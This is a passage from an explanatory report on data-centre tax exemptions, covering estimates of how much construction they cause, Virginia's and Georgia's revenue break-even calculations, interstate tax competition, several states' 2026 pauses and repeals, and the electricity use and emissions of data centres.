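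This method is better than Virginia's because it uses data on where companies actually built, but its fixed effects cannot remove influences that change over time and are missing from the model, such as a new transmission line. The estimate will also be too high if states tend to pass exemptions when a boom is already on its way, and too low if they tend to pass them when they are losing projects, as Virginia did. Floor area is a poor guide to investment now that two buildings of the same size can hold very different amounts of expensive AI hardware. Justice and Shepherd also give no margin of error, so a reader cannot tell whether the data also fit 15% or 45%.

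The 90% figure was not a measurement of Georgia, so the change from 90% to 30% does not mean that Georgia's exemption lost two thirds of its influence in three years.

For Minnesota, Justice and Shepherd (2025), in *Tax Expenditure Evaluation*, applied the same kind of model and did find a decline, from 50% in 2013 to 24% in 2024. They attribute it to other states loosening their requirements to compete. They considered synthetic control, which compares a state with a weighted mix of other states that had followed a similar path, but rejected it because they had doubts about the data and about the method's validity here.

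| Estimate | But-for share | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Virginia, 2019 | Up to 90% | Tax savings as a share of operating costs, applied to Bartik's scale |
| Georgia, 2022 | 90% | Borrowed from Virginia |
| Georgia, 2025 | 30% | Regression on data from all states |
| Minnesota, 2025 | 50% in 2013, 24% in 2024 | The same kind of regression |
| Business incentives in general, 2018 | 2% to 25% | Bartik's review of earlier research |

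It is easy to confuse the but-for share with total activity. In December 2025 Georgia's state auditors published a summary crediting the exemption with 28,350 construction-related jobs and 5,471 operations jobs. Three weeks later they cut the numbers to 8,505 and 1,641. *Error in state auditors' data center review inflated job production and economic* (2026), a report by Georgia's public broadcaster, GPB, noted that the auditors did not explain the error. Each new number is 30% of the old one, which shows that the first summary had counted every data-centre job in the state as a result of the exemption.

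Since 2022, data centres in the three counties around Seattle have been able to claim a Washington State tax exemption on servers and power equipment. The *2026 tax preference review* (2026) by JLARC, the state's legislative auditors, found that firms had so far used the exemption to refurbish existing sites but not to build new ones. Some of the refurbishment may have depended on the exemption. The firms saved an estimated $42.4 million between 2023 and 2026 and reported 53 new permanent jobs that paid a family wage. The auditors recommended letting the exemption expire.

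### When other states copy the exemption

Justice and Shepherd argue that an exemption becomes less effective as rivals adopt their own. JLARC argued in 2019 that competition between states had made Virginia's exemption more influential. Both can be right, because an exemption may give a state less of an advantage once its rivals have one too, while a state without one may lose more projects to them.

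Suppose three firms each plan a campus like the example campus, and each will build in either one state or its neighbour, whichever is cheaper. The exemption is worth $180 million per round of equipment. Leaving sales tax aside, building in the state instead of the neighbour would save $300 million for campus A and $100 million for campus B over the same period, but would cost $100 million more for campus C.

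| Who exempts servers | Campuses the state gets |
|---|---|
| Neither state | A and B |
| Only this state | A, B and C |
| Both states | A and B |
| Only the neighbour | A |

While the state is the only one with an exemption, it has three campuses, and one of them, campus C, came because of the tax relief, so the but-for share is a third. Once the neighbour copies the exemption, campus C goes there instead. The state then has the same two campuses it would have had if neither state had offered an exemption, so the but-for share relative to that baseline is zero, but the state still waives $360 million of tax per round of equipment.

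If the state now repeals its exemption and the neighbour keeps its own, campus B leaves too. Half of the state's data centres therefore depend on the exemption in this second sense. People in the industry made the same point to Justice and Shepherd, saying that incentives may not "seal the deal" but that the lack of them can "kill the deal".

A legislature considering repeal on its own needs to know how much data-centre construction the state would lose if other states kept their exemptions. The Georgia and Minnesota regressions may not measure this, because much of their data comes from years when fewer states had exemptions. Their estimates of 30% and 24% may therefore understate the loss. They are probably a better guide to how much the exemption has added to each state's data centres since states began competing.

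### How many jobs follow

Most published figures for data-centre jobs come from input-output models, which use fixed ratios to trace a firm's spending through its suppliers and its workers' purchases. These models can estimate how many jobs a given amount of spending supports, but the user has to decide how much of that spending is new. Hicks noted in *Data Centers and Local Job Creation* that the debate lacked published studies of cause and effect. Several research teams have since produced some.

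The economists Dany Bahar and Greg Wright assembled data on about 1,500 data centres and 52 projects that firms announced and then cancelled. Their summary, Brookings' *New evidence on data center employment effects* (2026), uses data from 2003 to 2024 to compare local labour markets where firms built with those where they cancelled. The cancelled projects matter because companies choose places with cheap land, power and fibre, and those places were already growing faster than others. Comparing them with ordinary counties would make that earlier growth look like an effect of the data centres.

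Over the decade after a county's first large data centre opened, employment in data processing was 56% higher than it would otherwise have been, and employment in telecommunications was 43% higher. Both industries are small in most counties, so the increases amount to about 100 to 200 jobs in a typical county. Wages did not change, and house prices rose by 2% to 5%. The main weakness is the comparison group, which has only 52 cancelled projects. A firm may also cancel because the local economy has worsened or because residents objected, which would make the places where firms built look better by comparison.

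An earlier version of the study by Bahar and Wright (2026) covered about 770 data centres and found, using synthetic control, that total private employment rose by 4% to 5%. The updated summary revises the results for employment, wages and house prices, and reports gains in particular industries.

Alvarez, Argente and colleagues (2026), in *Data Centers and Local Economies in the Age of AI*, predicted where data centres would grow by combining the industry's growth abroad with features that counties already had, such as being close to long-distance fibre. This should separate the effect of data centres from other local causes of growth. They found lasting increases in employment and in the number of businesses, with construction effects strongest in the early years. Altiorem's summary of the paper, published under the same title, reports that the effect on total employment falls by a third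 and loses statistical significance when counties are compared only with others in the same state. Georgia Tech's *The economic impact of data centers* reports gains in metropolitan counties but no measurable gains elsewhere, which weakens the case for relaxing requirements to attract data centres to rural areas, as some states do.

These studies all estimate a data centre's effect on a county. Multiplying that effect by the but-for share gives the incentive's effect. Suppose the example campus brings 200 jobs, the top of Bahar and Wright's range, and saves $36 million a year in sales tax. If the but-for share is 90%, a state with many such campuses gains an average of 180 jobs per campus and gives up $3.6 million a year per campus that it could have collected, or $20,000 a year for each job gained. If the share is 30%, it gains 60 jobs and gives up $25.2 million a year per campus, or $420,000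 a year for each job. The calculation leaves out the other taxes that the campus pays.

Simpler measures divide the whole tax saving by all the jobs, without estimating what share of them the incentive caused. JLARC calculated in 2019 that, on this basis, the exemption cost $223,125 per data-centre job, compared with $4,189 per job for the average Virginia incentive. Data centres were always likely to do badly on this measure. One company representative told JLARC that they are "not job creators; they are revenue producers".

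### Two kinds of data centre

Bahar and Wright also found that state incentives were worth about 2% of construction investment in counties with hyperscale data centres and 62% in counties with colocation data centres. They conclude that power, land and fibre determine where hyperscale companies build, and that tax breaks may matter more for colocation companies, which create fewer local jobs.

If that is right, a single but-for share for a whole state hides a large difference between hyperscale companies and other operators, and states could end the exemption for hyperscale companies without losing much construction. But a small incentive can still decide between two otherwise equal sites, so its size alone does not show that it has no effect.

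The percentages are also hard to reconcile with Virginia's. In fiscal 2025, operators there saved sales tax equal to nearly 14% of their spending on land, site works and buildings. The example campus would have about the same ratio if it divided its spending the same way. The 2% figure for hyperscale counties suggests that the data omit much of the sales tax relief, which many states do not publish by company. The 62% figure is possible only because incentives also cover equipment, which may cost several times as much as the building. The gap between the two kinds of county may be real, but the 2% figure is weak evidence that hyperscale companies would ignore the loss of an exemption.

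### When the exemption pays for itself in Virginia

The Virginia Department of Taxation expects the investments that operators made in fiscal 2024 and 2025 to generate $5.35 billion in state and local tax over five years (*R*). Operators saved $3.23 billion in sales tax on those investments, which is the forgone revenue (*S*). The break-even point is the but-for share (*b*) at which governments collect the same amount with the exemption as without it.

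With the exemption, they collect *R*. Without it, a share of 1 − *b* of the investment would still come, and it would yield sales tax as well as the other taxes. Governments would then collect (1 − *b*)(*R* + *S*). The two amounts are equal when

*b* = *S* / (*R* + *S*) = 3.23 / 8.58 ≈ 38%.

The department's calculation is different. It first subtracts *S* from *R*, to get a net $2.11 billion with the exemption, and then compares this with the same (1 − *b*)(*R* + *S*) without it. That doubles the break-even point:

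*b* = 2*S* / (*R* + *S*) ≈ 75%.

Subtracting *S* would make sense if *R* included the waived sales tax, or if the state had collected the tax and then paid it back out of *R*. By the department's own figures, *R* cannot include the waived tax, because the state's 4.3% tax on $54.8 billion of exempt purchases would be about $2.4 billion, and the state's entire part of *R* is only $1.7 billion. Nor did the state collect the tax and pay it back, because under an exemption the money never reaches the state. The department's method therefore counts the same tax against the exemption twice, once as a deduction from what governments collect and again as revenue that they would have collected without the exemption. The department partly acknowledges this in its list of limitations, where it notes that the effective cost would exclude tax on data centres that would not have come without the exemption.

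The table applies several but-for shares to both methods.

| But-for share | Revenue without the exemption | Gain or loss, if *R* is what governments collect | Gain or loss, department's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% (Virginia) | 0.86 | +4.49 | +1.25 |
| 75% | 2.11 | +3.23 | 0 |
| 38% | 5.35 | 0 | −3.23 |
| 30% (Georgia) | 6.01 | −0.66 | −3.89 |
| 25% (top of Bartik's range) | 6.43 | −1.09 | −4.32 |

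*Amounts in $ billion over five years, for state, regional and local governments together. The 75% and 38% rows use the unrounded break-even points.*

The department published the gain of $1.25 billion. If its 90% share is right, that figure is far too low, and Virginia's governments are $4.5 billion better off. At 30%, they lose $660 million, a moderate loss on forgone revenue of $3.23 billion. The choice between 90% and 30% affects the result more than the choice of method does, and neither estimate is solid enough to settle the question. Given how JLARC derived the 90%, a share near the break-even point seems more likely than one near the top of the table.

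The state alone breaks even at a but-for share of about 58%, because it gives up most of the sales tax and collects only a third of *R*. Local and regional governments together break even at about 19%, because they collect the property tax. At a but-for share of 30%, the state would lose about $1.1 billion over the five years, and local and regional governments would gain about $0.5 billion. Local governments would lose money only if the exemption were much less effective than Georgia estimates.

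The result depends on *R*, which is an estimate. The department's model stops after five years, although the buildings will go on yielding property tax, and it leaves out the tax on electricity use. Both choices make *R* too low. However, the model also makes *R* too high by ignoring local incentives and treating existing jobs as jobs that the exemption has saved. It also adds together two overlapping five-year periods, so it appears to count tax from many of the same workers twice. If *R* were a fifth lower, the break-even point would rise to 43%.

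More importantly, *R* measures only revenue. The calculation leaves out environmental damage and what governments spend on services for data centres and their workers, although JLARC reported that data centres need few local services. If the exemption brings in a data centre that pays $10 million in tax and does $15 million of damage to its neighbours' health, the calculation shows a gain of $10 million. A higher but-for share makes the exemption look better for the budget, but it also means the exemption caused more of the pollution.

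### Why a high return can still lose money

Justice and Shepherd calculate that Georgia's exemption adds $2.86 to the state's economic output (measured as value added) for every $1 of forgone revenue, but reduces the state's revenue every year from 2018 to 2030. Revenue falls because the added output consists mostly of wages and profits, and the state receives only a small part of it as tax.

If the 30% share is right, the exemption produced about $1.33 billion of value added in fiscal 2025. That generated $41.5 million of state tax, according to the auditors' summary of Justice and Shepherd. The state waived $474.2 million, so it recovered about 9 cents of each dollar waived. Because each dollar of value added generated only about 3.1 cents of state tax, the exemption would have to produce about $32 of value added per dollar waived for the state to break even.

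Justice and Shepherd overstate the loss, for the same reason as in Virginia. They subtract the full $474.2 million, but on their own estimate 30% of the data centres would not have come to Georgia without the incentive, so the state could not have collected that tax from them. The state's loss for the year would be about $290 million, not $433 million. On these figures, Georgia's state budget breaks even only if the but-for share is above 77%. The threshold would be lower for state and local governments combined, because local governments also collect property tax from the data centres.

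Other favourable figures count income instead of tax. Cardinal News' *A state study found that data center tax break was Virginia's 2nd* (2026) reports that the exemption ranked second among Virginia's incentives, with about $6 of labour income for each $1 exempted. JLARC's 2019 study found that the state got back 72 cents in revenue per $1, but that result depends on an assumed but-for share of 90%. With a share of 30%, the return would have been 24 cents, close to the 22 cents that JLARC's staff calculated in 2026. George Mason University's *Data Center Academic Report* (2022) cites an estimate, prepared for a technology trade group, that Virginia's data centres generated $15.3 billion of economic output in 2021. The same estimate included $174 million of state tax, about 1 cent per dollar of output.

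A study for the Ohio Chamber of Commerce does count tax, and it found $2.10 of revenue for every $1 that Ohio gave up. According to Justice and Shepherd, the study found that Ohio collected $5.2 billion of tax from 2017 to 2024, for a net gain of $2.7 billion. Those numbers fit together only if the study credits the incentives with all the tax that data centres paid, a but-for share of 100%. With Georgia's share of 30% and the first method above, the $2.7 billion gain becomes a loss of about $0.2 billion. Justice and Shepherd think that Good Jobs First makes the opposite assumption, a share of zero, when it treats all forgone revenue as a loss.

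A state can reasonably care about value added, since residents live on wages rather than tax receipts. The $2.86 is still a generous estimate, because it relies on the standard input-output assumption that the builders and electricians would not otherwise have been working in Georgia. Justice and Shepherd compare it with $1.32 from collecting the tax and spending it on public services, which is less than half as much.

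Most of Georgia's return comes from construction, however, and the projection assumes that firms keep starting new sites until 2030. In Minnesota, by contrast, construction peaked in 2013, and the model shows none from 2022 to 2024, while the state still gave up between $69 million and $98 million a year. The value added that Justice and Shepherd attribute to Minnesota's exemption fell from $254 million in 2013 to $21 million in 2024. Over those 12 years the exemption returned 98 cents of value added per dollar, less than the $1.19 they would expect from spending the money on public services.

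## Why governments compete with tax breaks

A state that loses revenue through an exemption can still have a reason to keep it, because it might lose even more if it repealed the exemption while other states kept theirs. Economists call this tax competition, in which governments lower their taxes to attract investment that could go elsewhere. Much of the result is displacement, meaning that incentives move construction from one place to another without adding to the total.

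### Two states and ten campuses

Suppose East and West are neighbouring states with equally good sites, and firms plan to build ten campuses like the example campus in one or the other. Each campus would owe $36 million a year in sales tax and $40 million in other state and local taxes. (Walczak's Loudoun County total, which includes no sales tax on equipment, comes to $37.5 million when scaled to 100 MW.) Each state gets five campuses if both treat servers alike, but if only one exempts servers, it gets all ten.

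| | West taxes servers | West exempts servers |
|---|---|---|
| East taxes servers | East 380, West 380 | East 0, West 400 |
| East exempts servers | East 400, West 0 | East 200, West 200 |

*State and local tax revenue in $ million a year.*

If West taxes servers, East can raise its annual revenue from $380 million to $400 million by exempting them. If West exempts them, East collects $200 million with an exemption and nothing without one. East therefore collects more by exempting servers whatever West does, and the same is true for West, so both adopt exemptions. Each then collects $180 million a year less than if neither had, even though firms build ten campuses in every case.

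The example assumes that every campus will move for a tax break. Suppose instead that only a share *m* of the campuses planned for the state without an exemption would leave. The first state to adopt an exemption then gains 5*m* campuses that pay $40 million each, but gives up $36 million on each of the five it already had. It gains overall only if *m* is above 36/40, or 90%. If a state's neighbour already has an exemption, the state can match it to keep campuses that would have left, and it gains overall if *m* is above 36/(36 + 40), or 47%.

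If the but-for share is between 47% and 90%, neither state would gain by adopting an exemption first, but once both have one, neither would gain by repealing it alone. An exemption that a legislature passed by mistake, or to win one project, could therefore last for decades. Georgia's estimated but-for share of 30% is below this range, though it may understate what a state would lose by repealing alone.

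Competition also weakens when one site is far better than the other. If East had power and fibre worth $50 million a year to each campus, all ten would go there despite an exemption in West, and East could tax the servers and collect $760 million. Prologis, for example, told Bloomberg Government that it chose the site of Project Sail, a proposed $17 billion campus in Coweta County, Georgia, mainly because power infrastructure was already nearby. But a developer may find several sites with good power and then choose between them based on tax.

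Two other assumptions matter less for the argument but affect the numbers. The number of campuses may rise above ten, because exemptions everywhere make servers about 6% cheaper and probably lead to some extra building. Legislators also care about more than revenue. If they value the jobs at each campus at $20 million a year, the threshold for going first falls from 90% to 60%. If each campus does $40 million of damage a year to the state's residents, the damage cancels out the other taxes, and an exemption never leaves the state better off.

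### Apple in 2009

When North Carolina competed with Virginia for Apple's data centre in 2009, its main offer was a change to corporate income tax. The new law let a company that invested $1 billion within nine years base the taxable share of its profit only on its sales in the state. Apple makes only a small part of its sales in North Carolina, so the data centre's buildings and payroll would hardly raise its income tax bill. Catawba County and the town of Maiden also cut the tax on Apple's buildings by half and on its equipment by 85%. Apple expected to employ about 50 people directly.

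The state tax relief was estimated at $300 million over 30 years, or $6 million per job, but only about $46 million of it fell in the first ten years. At a 7% discount rate, the whole package was worth roughly $100 million when Apple made its choice.

Apple knew how much more a site in North Carolina would cost than one in Virginia, but the legislators did not. If the difference was $3 million a year, for example, an incentive averaging $10 million a year was more than three times what the state needed to offer. A state without this information can overpay for a project, and the state that most overestimates a project's value is the most likely to win it.

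North Carolina later gave the same income tax formula to all corporations, completing the change in 2018, and most other states have moved in the same direction. The formula now does little to attract a company from another state that also uses it.

### The state pays and the county collects

The two-state example combines state and local revenue, which go to different governments. Suppose the example campus is in Loudoun County. At the county's 2024 rate of $4.15 per $100 of taxable value, each round of equipment yields about $187 million in county property tax over five years, more than six times the $30 million in local sales tax that the exemption removes.

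Using Virginia's division of the sales tax, and assuming that the state gets a third of the other taxes, the thresholds from the two-state example become:

| Whose budget | Going first pays if more than this share would move | Matching pays if more than this share would leave |
|---|---|---|
| State and local together | 90% | 47% |
| State alone | Never pays | 66% |
| Local governments alone | 38% | 28% |

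In this example, a state treasury would therefore never gain by starting the competition, even if every campus in the neighbouring state moved. Local governments would gain even if only a fairly small share of those campuses moved.

The same division appears in Coweta County, where Prologis estimates that Project Sail would pay the county $100 million a year in tax and employ 270 people. If equipment makes up 68% of the $17 billion investment, as it does in Virginia, Georgia's exemption would waive about $460 million of state sales tax on the first round of equipment. Matt Brass, a state senator who lives near the site, voted for the exemption in 2018 but led an effort in 2026 to end it for new projects. He told Bloomberg Government that local opposition had changed his mind (*Data Center Backlash Forces States to Rethink Generous Tax Break*, 2026). Brass expects data centres to keep coming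 to Georgia without the exemption. Governor Brian Kemp vetoed an earlier repeal in 2024, arguing that it would undermine investments companies had already made.

### Whether competition harms or disciplines governments

Critics call tax competition a "race to the bottom". The economists George Zodrow and Peter Mieszkowski gave this view a formal basis in 1986. In their model, a local government pays for its services by taxing capital, and some of the capital leaves when the tax rises. Each government counts this capital as lost, although another place gains it. All of them therefore set the tax too low and provide fewer services than their residents want.

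In a 1956 paper, Charles Tiebout gave a more favourable account of local competition. He argued that people who can move between many communities will choose one whose taxes and services suit them, so a community that wastes money loses residents. His model assumes that people know what each community offers, can move freely and have enough communities to choose from, and that no community's actions harm another.

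Wallace Oates and Robert Schwab applied this kind of reasoning to investment and pollution in 1988. In their model, many small jurisdictions compete for capital by choosing a tax rate on it and an environmental standard. A looser standard attracts capital, which raises residents' wages, but it also makes the air dirtier. Residents tighten the standard until the wages they would lose by tightening it a little more equal the value they place on the cleaner air. This standard is efficient, and competition does not weaken it. The tax on capital falls to zero, apart from any charge for public services that the capital uses, and this tax level is also efficient in the model.

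Their result depends on several conditions:

- Each jurisdiction is too small to affect the return that investors can get elsewhere.
- Pollution stays in the place that permits it.
- Residents have the same interests, and the government does what they want.
- The government can pay for services with a tax that does not drive capital away.

Data centres fit these conditions badly. The power plants that supply them may be in another state, and their greenhouse gases affect everyone. A landowner who sells a field to a developer has different interests from a neighbour who hears the cooling fans. A few very large companies make many of the investments, so they can bargain with a county, unlike the small, anonymous investors in the model.

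The condition about taxes matters especially for counties like Loudoun. Oates and Schwab showed that a government that relies on a tax on capital will set its environmental standards too low, because each investment it turns away also costs it revenue. At Loudoun's rate, the equipment at the example campus yields about $37 million a year in tax. Suppose cleaner generators would cost the owner $5 million a year and prevent $10 million of harm to residents. The county should require them, but officials who fear the owner would leave may weigh the $10 million against the $37 million and drop the idea. The country as a whole would lose little of that tax if the campus moved, because another county would probably collect a similar amount.

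The favourable view of competition is more convincing for the sales tax. If Walczak is right that states should not tax servers at all, competition pushes them towards a better tax system. But it pushes them to exempt the firms most able to leave. An accountant with one server is unlikely to move to avoid the tax, so legislatures can keep taxing small firms while exempting large ones.

### States that pulled back in 2026

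If every state were in the position of East and West, none would give up its exemption alone. But in 2026 several states restricted their exemptions or tried to, mostly for new projects.

Ohio's legislature voted in 2025 to end the state's sales-tax exemption for data centres, but Governor Mike DeWine vetoed the repeal (Signal Ohio). On 27 May 2026, DeWine paused new applications while a legislative committee studied the industry. Companies that already had exemptions kept them (Stein, 2026, *Legislature could rein in data centers' sales-tax break by taxing their equipment*). The pause therefore limits the number of recipients but not the cost of each exemption, because the existing agreements have no cap.

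In June, Ohio legislators negotiated a bill to create a separate electricity rate for data centres, regulate their water use and limit local tax abatements to 50%. Public radio station WYSU's *Tax break debate stalls new Ohio data center laws. What now?* (2026) reported that the bill failed because House members objected to extending the sales tax exemption. Senator Brian Chavez said that decades-long commitments limited what the legislature could do. Governor DeWine said in August that the pause would last until he left office, and WYSU's *DeWine* (2026) reported that both main candidates to succeed him wanted stricter terms for data centres. A Senate bill to bar new exemptions from October 2027 had its first hearing in late November, but Focal News' *Bipartisan Ohio Bill Aims to End Data Center Tax Break* (2026) described it as unlikely to pass in the few weeks left of the session.

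Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois announced a similar pause on 5 June, nine days after DeWine. The state stopped processing new agreements for its data-centre programme on 1 July. Earlier agreements continue, and companies can still seek local tax relief, according to *Illinois joins Ohio in ordering pause on data center tax credits* (Roy, 2026). Pritzker acted because the legislature had not raised data centres' electricity rates as he had asked. The POWER Act, a bill to regulate the industry's water and energy use, was still unresolved six months later. Negotiations broke down during the autumn session, according to *Data center inaction* (Dougherty, 2026). *Negotiations Over Illinois Data Center Regulations Stall* (Gopal, 2026) described a short session in January as the last chance to pass the bill.

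Washington's law of April 2026 is permanent and narrower. It ended the exemptions for replacement servers from 1 July and for data centres that qualify by refurbishing an existing site, according to Venable's *Data Center Tax Incentives Under Pressure as States Reassess Costs*. New data centres can still buy their first servers untaxed. This is consistent with the but-for share, because a firm that has already built a data centre is less likely to leave over the tax on replacement servers. The reasoning is weaker for a firm that has not yet built, since it can foresee that tax and choose another state.

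North Carolina's governor, Josh Stein, asked legislators to phase out all tax exemptions for large data centres by 2032. The budget deal they reached by early July ended only the electricity exemption and kept at least two others (Skibell, 2026, *North Carolina budget deal would trim but not eliminate data center tax*). The state's Commerce Department estimated that ending the electricity exemption could save $20 million a year. In Arizona, a three-year moratorium on new exemption certificates was reportedly part of the budget negotiations in June, according to Venable.

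Pennsylvania came close to fully repealing its tax exemption for data centres. Its House voted 197 to 5 on 25 June to end the exemption, which a state report projected would cost $114.8 million that fiscal year and $517.2 million by 2030–31. Williamsport Sun-Gazette's *State House votes to revoke tax break for data center industry* (2026) quoted the bill's supporters urging the Republican-controlled Senate to act. The final budget kept the exemption and only required data centres to report their energy use, according to Huangpu's *Lawmakers Up Transparency for Data Centers, Leave $2B Tax Exemption Untouched* (2026). Direct Message News' *Pennsylvania is on track to forgo close to $2 billion by 2031* (2026) reported that both chambers had passed repeal language in June, but even by its account no repeal reached the governor.

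These decisions are consistent with the two-state example, because the governments' circumstances differed from those in the table. Forgone revenue had grown far beyond forecasts, and voters were objecting to power bills, water use and noise. Both changes make an exemption less attractive even if rivals keep theirs. The pauses are also cautious, since a governor can lift one quickly if projects start to leave.

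### Whether firms moved

Business groups and unions predicted that firms would leave. Climate Jobs Illinois, which represents 15 unions, warned that Pritzker's pause would send billions of dollars of investment to Indiana, Kentucky and Ohio, although Ohio had already paused its own exemption. *Ohio calls time on data-center tax break after cost balloons* (Levy, 2026) reports that a union leader in central Ohio said developers who were finalising plans might reconsider.

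It is too early to test these predictions. By early December 2026, Ohio's pause had lasted six months and Illinois's five, while a large data centre usually takes years to plan and build. Construction in both states will continue for some time under older agreements. Changes in the number of new agreements would appear sooner but could be misleading. Illinois announced its pause almost four weeks before it took effect, so firms had a reason to sign early, and early signing would exaggerate the later drop. In Ohio, a firm that expects the next governor to restore the exemption might wait instead of moving.

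Local opposition complicates the comparison further. Data Center Watch, an industry researcher, estimated that such opposition had delayed or blocked projects worth about $64 billion nationwide. A developer who abandons a site in Illinois may therefore be leaving because of local opposition rather than the tax. A useful study would compare new projects in Illinois and Ohio with those in nearby states over several years. It would have to separate projects that needed a new agreement from those that already had one.

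In 2017 Sweden cut the electricity tax for data centres by about 97%, and in July 2023 it restored the full rate. At 2023 rates, the relief would have saved the example campus about 340 million kronor (roughly $32 million) a year, nearly as much as a 6% sales tax exemption. Less than a year after the relief ended, Microsoft announced a $3.2 billion expansion of its Swedish data centres. This shows that a company can still expand after a government withdraws a large tax break, though one investment during an AI boom cannot show how many others Sweden lost.

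### Competition between countries

Sweden's relief made each unit of electricity cheaper, so it rewarded data centres for using more power. Finland's government also decided in 2025 to end its reduced electricity tax for data centres and charge them the general rate from July 2026. At the general rate, the example campus would pay about €19 million more a year. The Nordic countries can attract data centres with cold air and low-carbon electricity, which gives them some of the advantage that East had with its better site.

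India, by contrast, used its February 2026 budget to offer foreign cloud companies a tax holiday until 2047 on services they sell worldwide from data centres in India. Sales to Indian customers must go through a local reseller, and the Indian company that runs the data centre still pays tax on its own profit. Without the holiday, a foreign company might worry that using servers in India would let the government tax part of its worldwide profit. India is therefore giving up a claim to tax it might never have collected, since the company could have kept its servers elsewhere.

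Malaysia lets approved data-centre companies deduct up to 100% of their capital spending from taxable income, in addition to normal depreciation, for up to ten years. At Malaysia's 24% corporate tax rate, a company that buys $3 billion of equipment could save $720 million, four times the US sales tax saving on the same purchase. But the company needs $3 billion of taxable profit in Malaysia to use the whole deduction. A data centre that earns a small margin by serving its own parent company would save much less.

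The tax relief is also only part of the reason for Malaysia's growth. Singapore stopped approving new data centres between 2019 and 2022 because of their demands on land and power, and the Malaysian state of Johor, just across the strait, became one of the region's main locations. Firms were willing to cross the border when Singapore refused them permission, and that refusal was a much stronger push than a 6% tax on equipment.

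### Rules and agreements against competing

The European Union (EU) limits this kind of competition by law. EU law defines state aid as an advantage that a government gives to selected firms or industries and that could distort competition and trade between member countries. Governments normally need the European Commission's approval before granting it, though standing exemptions cover many types, including some aid to poorer regions. If a government grants aid unlawfully, the Commission can make it recover the money. In 2024 the EU's highest court upheld an order for Ireland to collect €13 billion from Apple in a case about tax rulings.

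A low tax rate that applies to every company is generally not state aid, so EU countries can still compete through their general tax rules. To identify state aid, the Commission has to decide what the normal tax would have been, just as anyone who calls an exemption a subsidy has to choose a baseline. Sweden's reduced electricity tax rate was allowed partly because it was at least the EU minimum for businesses, which is only €0.50 per megawatt-hour.

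The United States has no equivalent control. In 2004 a federal appeals court ruled that an Ohio investment tax credit discriminated against interstate commerce, but in *DaimlerChrysler v. Cuno* (2006) the Supreme Court threw out the taxpayers' challenge because they had no right to sue. The Court did not decide whether such credits are constitutional. Congress could limit them, for example by taxing the benefit a firm receives, but has not done so.

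States can also agree to limit this competition. In 2019 Kansas and Missouri stopped offering incentives to firms that moved existing jobs across the state line within the Kansas City area. Both governments could see that they were paying to move the same jobs a few miles. The agreement still allowed other forms of competition, and in 2024 Kansas legislators authorised bonds for new stadiums to attract two of Missouri's professional sports teams.

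An agreement on data centres would be harder to write. If it banned only dedicated exemptions, Oregon would keep its advantage of having no sales tax, and New York could keep an exemption that covers every data centre. States could also replace sales tax relief with property tax abatements or cheap electricity. A firm can often choose among many states, so two neighbours that stop competing with each other may both lose projects to a third.

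The two-state example suggests that a joint repeal could last if between 47% and 90% of campuses would move, because neither East nor West would gain by breaking it. Each would collect $180 million a year more than before. If more than 90% would move, each state would gain by breaking the agreement, so it would need a penalty. The best candidates for an agreement are therefore groups of states that share an advantage firms cannot easily find elsewhere, such as spare power on the same regional grid. Illinois and Ohio paused their exemptions within nine days of each other without an agreement, and neither has promised the other to keep its pause.

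## The environmental costs and how they are measured

Residents' objections to power bills, water use and noise helped lead several states to restrict their exemptions in 2026. Most of these harms are external costs, which fall on people other than the buyer and seller and are not included in the price. Businesses in Virginia, for example, pay an average of about $95 for a megawatt-hour (MWh) of electricity. Muller (2026), in *Measuring the Impact of Data Centers in the United States Economy*, estimates that generating each MWh for the state's data centres does about $92 of damage to the climate and people's health.

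Data centres pay some apparently external costs themselves, such as when they pay a water utility for a new pipe. Pollution within legal limits can still be an external cost, because fine particles harm people even at concentrations below the federal standard. Data centres can also raise other customers' electricity bills, but that cost depends on how regulators set rates.

An activity with external costs may still be worthwhile. Muller attributes about $3.7 billion of yearly damage to AI in the United States, and calculates that this would be only 2.4% of the gain if AI raised the country's output by 0.5%. However, the gains often go to people other than those harmed.

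### How much electricity data centres use

US data centres used 192 terawatt-hours (TWh, or million MWh) in 2024, or 4.7% of the country's electricity, according to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026). About 220 example campuses would use the same amount. The study's main forecast for 2030 is 649 TWh, or 11.8%, with a range from 521 to 843 TWh.

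These estimates start from the number of servers that manufacturers ship and add up the power that the servers and their cooling would draw. They depend most on how much power AI servers are assumed to use when idle or answering queries. Assuming a higher value raises the 2030 forecast to 782 TWh.

Muller's figure for 2025 is higher, at 251 TWh, but about 20% of it is cryptocurrency mining, which Smith and colleagues leave out. The remaining 200 TWh or so fits well with 192 TWh a year earlier. E&E News' *Data centers' global power consumption jumps 17%* reports another figure, 256 TWh, from an industry think tank.

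Data centres worldwide used about 485 TWh of electricity in 2025, according to *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* by the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body. That is 1.7% of the 28,600 TWh the world consumed, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026). The IEA expects data centres to use 950 TWh in 2030.

The two forecasts for 2030 are hard to reconcile, because together they imply that the United States' share of the world's data-centre electricity use will rise from about 46% in 2024 to 68%. The IEA expects shortages of grid connections, turbines and chips to slow construction, while Smith and colleagues do not model changes in the supply of grid power. Their 649 TWh is probably best read as what the expected equipment would use if firms could power all of it.

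### From electricity to carbon dioxide

Analysts estimate a data centre's carbon dioxide emissions by multiplying its electricity use by an emission factor, the tonnes released per MWh. Fuel data in *Environmental and Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence Data Centers* (Bolaños-Zuñiga and Lamadrid, 2026) give about 0.40 tonnes per MWh for a gas plant, 0.78 for a diesel generator and 0.93 for a coal plant. Nuclear, wind and solar plants emit no carbon dioxide while running.

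An average emission factor is a grid's total emissions divided by the total electricity it generates. A marginal factor is the increase in emissions from using one more MWh. Suppose a grid gets half its power from gas and half from nuclear and solar plants that already run as much as they can. Its average factor is 0.20 tonnes per MWh, but any extra power has to come from gas, so its marginal factor is 0.40. The example campus, which uses 876,000 MWh a year, would be responsible for about 175,000 tonnes a year using the average factor and 350,000 using the marginal one.

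Bolaños-Zuñiga and Lamadrid argue that the marginal factor is right for new demand. Muller uses averages, assuming that data centres run day and night and so draw mainly on plants that do the same. The marginal factor is better for estimating the emissions a new campus adds this year. But a campus that operates for 20 years also affects which plants companies build or keep open, which an hourly marginal factor does not capture. If a utility keeps a coal plant open for the campus, the true factor approaches 0.93, and if it builds solar panels and batteries instead, the factor approaches zero.

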